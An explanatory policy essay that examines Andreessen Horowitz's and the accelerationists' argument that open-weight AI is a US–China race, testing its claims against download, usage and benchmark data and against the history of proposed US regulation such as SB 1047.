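# Open-weight AI as a US–China race: the case made by Andreessen Horowitz and the accelerationists

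## What do a16z and the accelerationists claim, and what do they ask for?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are available for anyone to download. A company or hobbyist with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further for purposes the developer never considered. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models, from China, are open-weight, and so are Meta's Llama models, from the United States. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on the servers of their developer or a licensed host, and customers can use them only remotely.

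American companies build the strongest closed models, but Chinese companies have done much better in open-weight models. Since early 2025, Americans have argued about why that is and how much it matters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the best-known case that it matters a great deal and that American regulation is partly to blame. Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible with little restriction, make a similar case.

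Both camps usually write "open source" where they mean open-weight. Open-source software has public code and a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Strictly, an open-source AI model would come with its code and enough information about its training data for outsiders to study and rebuild it, but most open-weight developers do not publish that much. In a footnote to *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a16z's fullest statement on the subject, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) explain that they use "open" for a wide spectrum of approaches, some of which other people would not count as open source.

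Safety tuning is training that makes a model refuse or avoid harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. It can overshoot, so that the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Developers apply safety tuning to their own models, whereas regulation is imposed on them by governments. A critic could blame either for holding American models back, but would need different evidence for each.

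### The people making the case

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009. Martin Casado, a general partner, leads its infrastructure practice and earlier co-founded the networking company Nicira. Anjney Midha was a general partner in 2025, when he and Casado often spoke on the subject together. Most of the firm's policy writing comes from Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer and a former prosecutor, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy. Collin McCune is its chief lobbyist in Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cites current and former aides who say that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides now regularly make a16z their first outside call on AI policy.

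The best-known voice of e/acc is Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as "Beff Jezos" and runs the AI hardware startup Extropic. E/acc is a loose online movement with no official policy, so its positions are hard to establish. The nearest thing to a formal statement comes from the Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit lobby group in Washington that opposes what it calls "the escalating panic around AI." Verdon sits on its board, and it introduces him on its website as "a founder of the Effective Accelerationism movement," but the Alliance does not speak for every follower of e/acc.

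### The argument in five steps

Put together from the April 2026 paper and from what a16z's partners have said elsewhere, the argument runs as follows:

1. Startups and researchers around the world will build most AI on open models, because open models are cheap and easy to modify.
2. Whoever supplies those models will shape the infrastructure that everyone else builds on, and the values that come with it.
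3. China now supplies them.
4. American regulation, and the safety demands behind it, helped to bring this about.
5. The government should therefore promote open models, and should regulate harmful uses of AI while leaving its development alone.

The argument starts with a forecast about who will build on open models, not about whether most people will use them directly. Casado grants that closed models bring in most of the money. But he argues in the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026) that hobbyists, academics and startups work with open tools and that their work "tends to be the future," as it was with the Linux operating system. Ramaswamy and Perault add a price argument, citing research which estimates that a switch from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. That estimate is a little awkward for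 them. The savings were possible because so many customers were still paying for closed models, which suggests that price alone does not determine which models customers choose.

The claim that suppliers gain influence rests on two mechanisms, timing and content. On timing, Casado imagines a Chinese company that keeps its largest model to itself for six months before releasing it, so that American startups that depend on its releases are always half a year behind. This would work even if the models' answers were neutral. On content, Ramaswamy offers the Tiananmen Square killings as a "trivial" but important example of a topic that Chinese models treat differently, and he expects such differences to matter more as AI becomes the main way people use computers.

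The paper bases its claim that China is now the supplier on adoption figures, including an estimate that 80% of developers building with open tools use Chinese ones.

a16z's own people hedge most when they blame regulation for China's lead in open models. Ramaswamy and Perault write that skepticism about open models after the launch of ChatGPT "likely cast a shadow" over American developers and "likely slowed innovation." They also report that the restrictive proposals of those years, such as California's SB 1047, failed, so the harm they have in mind must come mainly from the fear of rules. Casado says much the same but adds a stronger qualification, telling his colleagues that it is incorrect to reduce China's lead to "just regulation." He gives two other causes. The first is that American labs worry that people will extract copyrighted material from an open model and sue, which he surmises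 is why the labs train their open releases on synthetic data. The second is that China's strength in open models is what "you'd actually expect from a number two," because the runner-up in a technology gives its product away to win users while the leader keeps its own proprietary.

This last explanation is a serious alternative to the one a16z's case depends on. If runners-up naturally choose openness, China might have taken the lead in open models even if American legislators had never discussed AI. Ramaswamy saw the difficulty and asked Casado for concrete examples. Casado described engineers who ask about regulation before joining a startup, and an investor who had just withdrawn a funding offer to a startup because of regulatory uncertainty. These are real harms if the accounts are right, but neither example involves an American lab deciding not to release a model.

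The conclusion is that government should provide public computing for researchers and leave AI development alone. Public computing might help American open models regardless of why China got ahead, but the case for leaving development alone depends much more on the claim that interference, or the threat of it, put those models behind.

a16z also has a separate argument for that demand, which owes nothing to China. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, rested it on precedent: governments have long regulated how people use technology, and no single law governs how companies build computers. Ramaswamy's favorite example is malware. Writing it is not in itself a crime, partly because security testers need the same techniques, but using it to break into someone's computer is. Casado adds that legislators cannot write sensible rules for development until they know AI's marginal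 risk, by which he means the risk it adds to what existing computer systems already allow. (In the debate over open models, the phrase usually means the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing tools already allow.) He would accept rules on development if someone demonstrated a new danger of that kind. He does not think anyone has.

Perault put to Casado the obvious objection that lawmakers waited for evidence with social media, and many now regret it. Casado replied that social media is a use of the internet, and that nobody sensible wishes the internet had never existed. That is a fair answer about research in general, but it is less reassuring about open weights, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, even if a danger is discovered after release. Ramaswamy and Perault make a related point for their own purposes,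 noting that developers cannot revoke open-source licenses.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the AI Action Plan

Andreessen was using China as an argument well before Chinese open models became a concern. Mollman (2023) reported that in July 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington, and that they would "go very differently" depending on whether China came up. At that time, China was just as useful an argument for people on the other side, who worried that if American companies published their best models, Chinese companies would copy them.

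DeepSeek reversed this in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model that Americans wanted to copy. R1 matched or beat leading American models on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek said it had spent a fraction of what its American rivals spend. Investors responded by selling off American technology stocks. Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment," a remark that ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes as famous.

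a16z drew the lesson within days. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, written by another of the firm's partners, held that DeepSeek had confirmed how counterproductive the Biden administration's "anti-open source AI strategy" had been. He also stated the values argument in its broadest form. Whoever controls AI, he wrote, will control the answers to questions about June 4, 1989, the Covid lockdowns, Israel and the number of genders. But Rampell's account of the policy is badly overstated. He claimed that Biden's executive order on AI sought to "bar open source as an alleged threat to national security." The order warned of security risks from open weights, acknowledged their benefits, and asked for public input. The review that followed recommended that the government monitor open models and leave them unrestricted.

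Meanwhile, the new Trump administration was asking the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 responses by the March 15, 2025, deadline, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, the page where NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published them. The wording of the request already favored a16z's position, since the administration asked how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

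There is surprisingly little about open models in a16z's public summary of its response, given what came later. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) built the case around "Little Tech," the firm's name for startups. They asked that the federal government, not the states, take the lead in regulating AI models. They wanted the law to punish harms and leave model development alone, arguing that a startup with no lawyer on staff cannot keep up with complicated compliance rules. They also asked the government to pay for infrastructure and training, including a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. They presented China as the country that will win if startups lose, and R1 as a warning of what happens when a country neglects competitiveness.

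Open models appear in a single sentence near the end, as something the United States should "continue to support" because they lower barriers to entry and provide transparency. The sentence does not mention China, and "continue" seems inconsistent with the firm's later claim that hostile policy had been scaring developers away from open releases.

Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), dated March 14, contains much more of the five-step argument. The Alliance said that American companies used to dominate open releases, but that some observers now think China is the main provider, and that companies worldwide will depend on whatever open models are available. It also called AI models "carriers of the culture in which they originate," because people go to them for information and opinions. Chinese models answer sensitive questions in ways the Chinese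 Communist Party finds acceptable, so if those models dominate, Chinese narratives may dominate too. The Alliance concluded that it would be dangerous for Washington to restrict open models while other countries did not, and it wanted research funders such as the defense agency DARPA to support new ones.

The rest of the Alliance's list goes further than a16z's. The Alliance wanted federal law to override state AI rules, and wanted the United States to stay out of AI treaties and withdraw from existing agreements that conflict with American policy. Its causal argument is weaker. It asserts that the Biden administration's "heavy-handed safety regulations" disproportionately hurt American innovators, but names no company or model that they hurt.

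The White House's July 2025 Action Plan has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI." It lets developers choose between open and closed release and commits the federal government to creating a supportive environment for open models. It calls for leading American open models founded on American values, on the grounds that such models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and it recommends better access to computing power for startups and academics. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who annotated the passage in his newsletter Interconnects, saw a real shift from the Biden order. According to him, that order said little about open models, except that it would have covered any model, open or closed, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

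So the first two steps of the argument, and part of the fifth, had more or less become official policy. The section on open models does not mention China and contains no protection from liability. We can't tell from the overlap whether the two submissions influenced the result, since thousands of other people also wrote in.

a16z's partners took it as vindication all the same. In August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast episode, traced how Washington had moved from talk of pausing AI to talk of winning a race. The firm's description of the episode credits China's rapid progress with helping to change the story. Midha was still worried about the race itself: in October, Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the state of open-source competition "not a particularly encouraging picture."

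### "Promote and protect"

The April 2026 paper turned the theme into policy proposals. Under "promote," Ramaswamy and Perault want officials to publicly support open models so that developers stop fearing a future crackdown. They want agencies to release their own AI tools under open licenses, and research funders to require grant recipients to do the same when the material is not sensitive. They again call for a competitiveness institute and cite state computing projects such as New York's Empire AI as examples to follow for public infrastructure.

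They also want the government to buy open-source tools, but their paper is inconsistent about whether agencies should favor them. In one passage they predict that more developers will choose open source if the government signals that it "typically prefers" it. In the next they endorse the existing federal rule that agencies should consider open and proprietary products on equal terms, without preconceived preferences.

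The "protect" half lists what government should not do. It should not ban open models, either outright or through what the paper calls "bans in disguise," meaning rules that an open developer cannot obey. One example would be a law requiring developers to revoke a user's license, since open licenses are irrevocable. Duties to disclose information should normally fall on the company that did the original training, because a developer who adapted someone else's model may not have the information. State laws should not apply to out-of-state developers just because someone has deployed their model in the state. Export controls should keep their traditional exemptions for open source.

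The most consequential item is liability. Ramaswamy and Perault hold that open-source developers should not be liable for downstream misuse, and that in most cases responsibility should lie with the company that brings a product to users. The argument is that open developers have little control over what strangers do with their models. This rule works well enough when a company stands between the developer and the user. But when a criminal downloads the weights and runs them at home, the only person left to hold responsible is the criminal, who may be abroad or impossible to identify. The developer was the last party who could have tested the model or held it back before it became public. a16z accepts this gap because it thinks the benefits of open development are large and the added risks largely unproven. Someone who rates those risks higher will reasonably want developers to have at least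 some duties before release.

The firm has a financial interest in these policies because it invests in startups. Casado's job, as a16z describes it, includes investing in "advanced AI systems and foundational compute." Public computing would lower costs for AI startups, government purchasing would bring customers to those that sell open-source tools, and a liability exemption would remove a legal risk for those that release open models. The firm replies in its roadmap for federal AI legislation that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it gains from trustworthy products and durable markets and loses by chasing short-term valuations. The argument has some merit, but a fund can want a durable market and still prefer that someone else pay for accidents. The firm's financial interest is most important to remember when the evidence comes from inside the firm, such as Casado's account of what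 startups tell him when they seek funding.

Startups also benefit from cheap Chinese models, and a16z's agenda does not ask Washington to ban them. By July 2026, others were pressing for restrictions on open models. In a podcast episode about the dispute, Horowitz defended open models as critical for security and competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). A group of technology companies also rejected a ban on open weights in a letter discussed by the think tank CEPA.

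### Regulation or safety tuning?

All of this concerns what governments do. Neither a16z's March 2025 summary nor its April 2026 paper argues that safety tuning has made American models worse or driven users to Chinese ones. The Alliance's submission doesn't argue this either, although it is much harsher about the field of AI safety, whose experiments it calls "rigged." It objects to the use of those experiments to justify regulation, not to models that decline to answer.

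Andreessen has come closer, in a 7,000-word manifesto attacking AI "doomers." *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) reported on it. "Thought police" refers to control over what people, or in this case machines, may say, so the phrase could cover a complaint about tuned answers. But the manifesto dates from June 2023, before China led in open models, so it could not have been explaining that lead.

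Eric Hartford, whom a16z has funded, makes "uncensored" models by retraining open-weight models to stop refusing requests. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media, and he compared a model that refuses him to a toaster or a car with opinions of its own. His objection is about ownership and does not depend on competition with China. Funding him does not show that a16z blames safety tuning for the state of the race.

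## Do Chinese labs lead in open models, and does the lead give China influence?

a16z's case needs Chinese labs to be the main suppliers of open models, and it needs supply to bring influence. The first claim is largely true, but the size of the lead depends on whether one measures what the models can do, how often people download them, or how much people use them.

### Capability

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka compared scores on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, scored 337. Amazon's Ergo, the top American open model, scored 323, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Raschka then found the first day a publicly available closed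 model had reached each open model's score. By this measure, Kimi was 93 days behind the closed models and Ergo was 177. Amazon had released Ergo's weights only two days before.

The Chinese lead is also about two years old. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates it to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 overtook the top American open model on Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The lead has held since. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, found that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026.

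It is less certain how close these models come to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model scored above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 on a different Artificial Analysis index when it came out. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Models can be trained on public questions, so their scores on public tests may overstate their ability.

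### Downloads

The Chinese lead in downloads is much larger, but it depends on one company, Alibaba. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million of the Chinese downloads. (The 700 million that Ramaswamy and Perault cite is Qwen's total as of January.) The other Chinese labs together had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama.

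Qwen's total owes a lot to very small models. These are cheap to run, and automated software tests download them again and again, which inflates the count. A company that downloads a large model once and copies it to a thousand of its own machines adds only one. Lambert and Brand therefore also rank models by size, measured in billions of parameters (another word for weights). These were the most downloaded in each class as of May 2026:

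| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Country | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | China | 207 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | US | 152 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | US | 68 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | US | 22 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | US | 38 million |
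| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 25 million |

American models come first in four of the seven classes. But cumulative counts favor older models such as Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. The counts for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are more impressive, because those models only came out in August 2025.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, found a far narrower Chinese lead. It counted at most one download per user per day and included image generators and other kinds of model. Among models less than a year old, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals and international online groups had well over half. Some of the most popular of these repackage other people's models to run on home computers, so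 the figures partly hide where the underlying models came from. The data also end just as Qwen's lead was growing.

The most relevant count for a16z's argument is of derivatives, the modified versions of existing models that developers upload for others to use. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023, according to Lambert and Brand. This is good evidence that developers who share their derivatives now mostly start from Chinese models, but it leaves out companies that keep theirs private.

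In October 2025 Midha predicted that a wave of American open-weight models would begin within three to five months, and he credited the AI Action Plan with clearing the way for a Western comeback (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*). He was right about the wave. By late March 2026 Nvidia had released Nemotron 3 Super, one of the most successful launches in its size class, and Thinking Machines Lab, Meta and Amazon released notable models later in the year. But the newer American developers that Lambert and Brand followed had only about 56 million downloads in total by March, and in November 2026 the best open model was still Chinese.

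a16z's own publicity has sometimes ignored the American releases altogether. In January 2026, the firm's description of a podcast episode, *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), had US companies going "silent after releasing Llama 3." Meta had released Llama 4 by then, and OpenAI had released gpt-oss.

### Use, and the "80%" figure

The best-known number in this debate comes from Casado. In August 2025 The Economist quoted him as saying there was an 80% chance that a startup pitching to a16z was using a Chinese open model. He later clarified that he meant 80% of the 20–30% of applicants that used open models at all, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. That works out to 16–24% of all applicants, or about one in five.

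Others kept repeating the number without the correction. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, attributed to an a16z partner a rough estimate that 80% of US startups build on Chinese models. Quartz reported that, by some estimates, around 80% of American AI startups use Chinese models.

a16z's April 2026 paper does include Casado's condition, but it changes who the number is about. Ramaswamy and Perault write that "among developers building with open source tools, 80% are using Chinese open source tools." Casado was describing companies that wanted money from one American venture firm, and there is no particular reason to think that developers in general make the same choices. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* then gave the developer version as something "a report shows." By that point, one investor's impression of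 his own meetings had become a statistic about developers everywhere.

The firm's other usage figure comes from records of actual use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. The records showed which model handled each request but not the text of the request. Chinese open models handled nearly 30% of tokens in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% over the whole year, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from the rest of the world, and closed models handled most of the remainder.

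Ramaswamy and Perault cite only the peak, and they call it a share of "all AI usage" when it is a share of OpenRouter's traffic. The yearly average understates the share Chinese models had reached by the end of the year, since their use grew mostly in the second half. Using data on the ten most popular open models each month, Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

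OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical. A company that only wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, in which case it won't appear in OpenRouter's data. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data for their study but decided against it, partly because it overrepresents models that are hard to get elsewhere.

a16z also had money in the company. It led OpenRouter's $12.5 million seed round in February 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload*, and Casado (2026), in *OpenRouter & Stripe*, says that it invested again in the next round. The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) reported. Two of the study's five authors, including Midha, worked at a16z. The investment gave the firm a reason to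 present OpenRouter as a window on the whole market, which the study does. It gave no obvious reason to exaggerate the Chinese share, and the study did publish the unexciting average.

Open models look marginal in spending data. *Everyone Is Wrong About Open Source AI in the Enterprise*, a blog post by Decagon, which sells AI customer-service agents, puts them at 11% of large companies' spending on language models, down from 19% a year earlier. Nolan's 2026 article cites data from the finance company Ramp showing that in July 2026, 6.1% of its customers that buy AI paid for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

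But spending understates how much open models are used, because they are cheap. According to MIT Sloan, they handle about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens and cost 87% less to run than closed models. At those rates, they would account for only about 3% of spending.

### Does supplying the weights bring influence?

Casado worries that Chinese labs could delay their releases by six months. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights, but the delay lasted only twelve days, from October 23 to November 4, 2026. Even if a lab waited much longer, startups could turn to another supplier. Judging by Ergo's position, losing access to new Chinese models would currently set startups back about three months.

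Developers seem willing to switch. Meta had 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August none of its models made the monthly top ten. Xiaomi released a model that December and had 27.2% by January 2026. A supplier that can lose its customers this quickly has little influence over them. Switching is harder for companies that have retrained a particular model. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, and the legal technology firm Harvey built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Still, both can keep running the copies they have, whatever Alibaba and Moonshot do.

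Luong sees technical standards as a different route to influence. As an example, she credits DeepSeek R1 with popularizing mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of a large model runs at a time, and says that leading models now commonly use it. Any good published idea has this kind of influence, though, and American labs benefited from the design too. Luong also argues that wide deployment gives China valuable data, but the data she has in mind come mainly from Chinese factories. An American company that runs Qwen on its own servers need not send any data to Alibaba.

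The concern about values has better evidence. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI was not a disinterested observer, because it had instructions under the AI Action Plan to look for this. But a higher count is unsurprising, since Chinese law requires public AI services to follow the Party's line on sensitive subjects. The comparison doesn't show how often the problem comes up in ordinary use, and CAISI did not measure whether such answers change anyone's opinions.

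Other developers can remove much of this bias. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as the original.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) later tested smaller models from DeepSeek and Perplexity, both built on Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's version, which it had trained on R1's outputs, gave answers in line with the Party's positions, so the bias had spread to a model that was originally American. Perplexity's version answered freely, but some of the censored answers came back in a copy compressed to use less memory.

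Perplexity set out to remove the censorship, but a company that retrains Qwen to review contracts has little reason to check how the model answers questions about Tiananmen. Its customers may not know that the model is Chinese. After the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026, an outside developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Leftover political bias will rarely matter in a coding tool or a contract reviewer, but it would matter more in a search engine, a school tutor or a news summarizer.

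Ramaswamy and Perault struggle to take a consistent position on influence. They oppose liability for open developers because these developers have little control over how others use their models, yet they want American leadership because suppliers shape what others build. Both claims can be true if a lab's influence comes from choices it makes before release, which later developers inherit unless they undo them. But that makes the period before release unusually important, and that is when a16z least wants the government to interfere.

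## Have regulation and safety tuning held American open models back?

No US law restricted the release of open-weight models while China was catching up. Officials considered several rules between 2023 and 2025 that could have affected releases, but none that took effect restricted them. a16z must therefore show that developers held back because they feared restrictions that never took effect. The claim that safety tuning held models back, which a16z hardly makes, is easier to test because researchers can count how often a model refuses requests.

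### Washington's proposals

The proposal that best fits a16z's story came in September 2023 from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The AI policy database AGORA reproduces the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The senators wanted companies that develop models as sophisticated as GPT-4 to register with an independent body, which would grant licenses only to developers that tested their models before deployment. They also wanted Congress to limit the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia. A developer can't release a model openly and keep it out of China, so strict limits would have ended open releases of advanced models. But the framework was a short list of principles, and Congress never enacted it.

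President Biden then ordered a study of open weights in an October 2023 executive order. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out and received 332 public comments. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA measured marginal risk against closed models and existing tools, as is usual, but added a third condition. It counted a future release's risk as marginal only if the release added to what people could already do with the weights in circulation, since nobody can take those back.

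That last condition is hard to test in time. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so, as NTIA acknowledged, they might find evidence for restricting a model only after its release. The agency concluded that it could show neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. Ramaswamy and Perault write that the report "rebutted and questioned claims about the risks of open source AI," which is about half right. NTIA found that no existing model gave would-be makers of biological or chemical weapons more help than the internet did. But it also warned that people can strip the safeguards from open models, and wanted the government to keep the option of restricting later ones.

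The Biden administration's last major AI rule favored open models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the announcement by BIS, the department's export-control bureau. The bureau did not believe that any existing model met the criteria for a license, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), but a company with a model that met them could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to start complying with it.

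### Would SB 1047 have banned open source?

California came closest to passing a law that would have affected open releases. Its legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025) lists "banning open source" among the bill's obligations.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains no such ban. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model that any American company had released by then, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. DeepSeek V3, which put China in the lead that December, took roughly 3 × 10^24, so the bill would not have covered an identical model trained and published by an American lab.

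The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but only the copies they controlled. Many open-source developers feared that it would force them to build in a kill switch. The California Assembly's analysis also noted that the requirement was limited to copies under the developer's control, and said the open-source community could "rest easy." A startup that adapted someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer only if it spent over $10 million on the retraining and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

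a16z has a better case about the very largest open models. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to test whether the model, or a modified copy, could help cause mass casualties or comparable disasters, including cyberattacks on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The tests had to allow for other people removing the safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. A closed developer can reduce that risk by monitoring its customers and cutting some of them off. An open developer can't, so some models might have been legal to sell access to but illegal to publish.

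The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable. Ramaswamy and Perault quote Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, who compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability for violations onto users, although open licenses usually disclaim as much liability as possible. These are reasonable objections to a conditional restriction on a few future models, and a16z could have made them without calling the bill a ban.

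The earliest draft, from February 2024, would have covered more models because it had no cost threshold and included models that could be expected to perform as well as those above the computing threshold. Developers who read that version had more reason to worry. McCune does say that "some versions" would have affected hobbyists, but he was writing a year after the legislature settled on the final text. Newsom's objection was nearly the opposite of a16z's. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

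### Did fear of regulation stop releases?

a16z's April 2026 paper says that hostility to open models "likely cast a shadow." Three months earlier, in the podcast description that overlooked Llama 4 and gpt-oss, a16z had gone much further and claimed that regulatory fear had "killed American open-source development." Some effect is plausible. Training a large model takes months and a great deal of money, and a company that expects a crackdown may choose to stay closed well before any law passes.

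The most direct evidence would be a developer saying that it had withheld a particular model for this reason. The next best would be releases that stopped when the threat grew and resumed when it faded. Neither of a16z's statements names a withheld model.

The one clear case of a developer holding back an open model because of regulation comes from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. The license for those models then excluded people and companies based in the EU. But Meta released the same models in the United States, where a16z says regulation has held open models back.

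The American record is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threat of regulation strongly deterred open releases. In June 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand answers about the leak of the first Llama model. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. It published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while California's legislature considered SB 1047, with an essay by Zuckerberg on why open source was good for Meta. Google, Nvidia, xAI and Databricks also released open models in 2024.

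That threat faded in 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January and his administration endorsed open models in the AI Action Plan in July. Yet Meta, the most important American open developer, became more cautious. A week after the plan came out, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

OpenAI's history also fits poorly with the view that regulation held American open models back. The company kept the details of GPT-4 secret in March 2023, citing competition and safety. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In March 2025, four months before the Action Plan, OpenAI announced that it would release an open model. Chinese competition seems to have changed its position without help from the federal government.

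The fear may have mainly affected startups, which leave no public record of the models they decided not to train. Casado's anecdotes about nervous engineers and investors fit this explanation and could well be true. But fear can explain why China overtook the United States in top open models only if it deterred companies with enough chips to compete with Alibaba and DeepSeek, and several American companies with that many chips kept releasing models.

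The state laws that did pass came too late to explain a lead that began in December 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below a computing threshold and removing a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to an earlier Assembly analysis.

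New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Ramaswamy and Perault object that its early versions covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so the law could have applied to a developer elsewhere because someone else ran its model there. The revenue threshold exempts most startups. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are far above it but can afford the legal costs.

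Chinese developers work under stricter rules than any of these. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values." If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models on at least 500 questions they should refuse and at least 500 they should answer. A model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so the authorities discourage over-refusal as well as forbidden answers.

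These rules exempt research and products that are not offered to the public in China, so publishing weights does not by itself trigger them. That may be why the rules haven't discouraged open releases. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all run public services in China, and they took the lead while paying to comply. This suggests that regulating AI in general is not enough to make a country lose the race.

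### Why else might China lead?

Open models are a poor business for a company that makes its money selling access to its models. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, separates the cost of developing a model from the cost of running it. Anyone who downloads the weights pays only the running cost. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. Once the weights are public, another company can run the same model without having to earn back what Moonshot spent on research.

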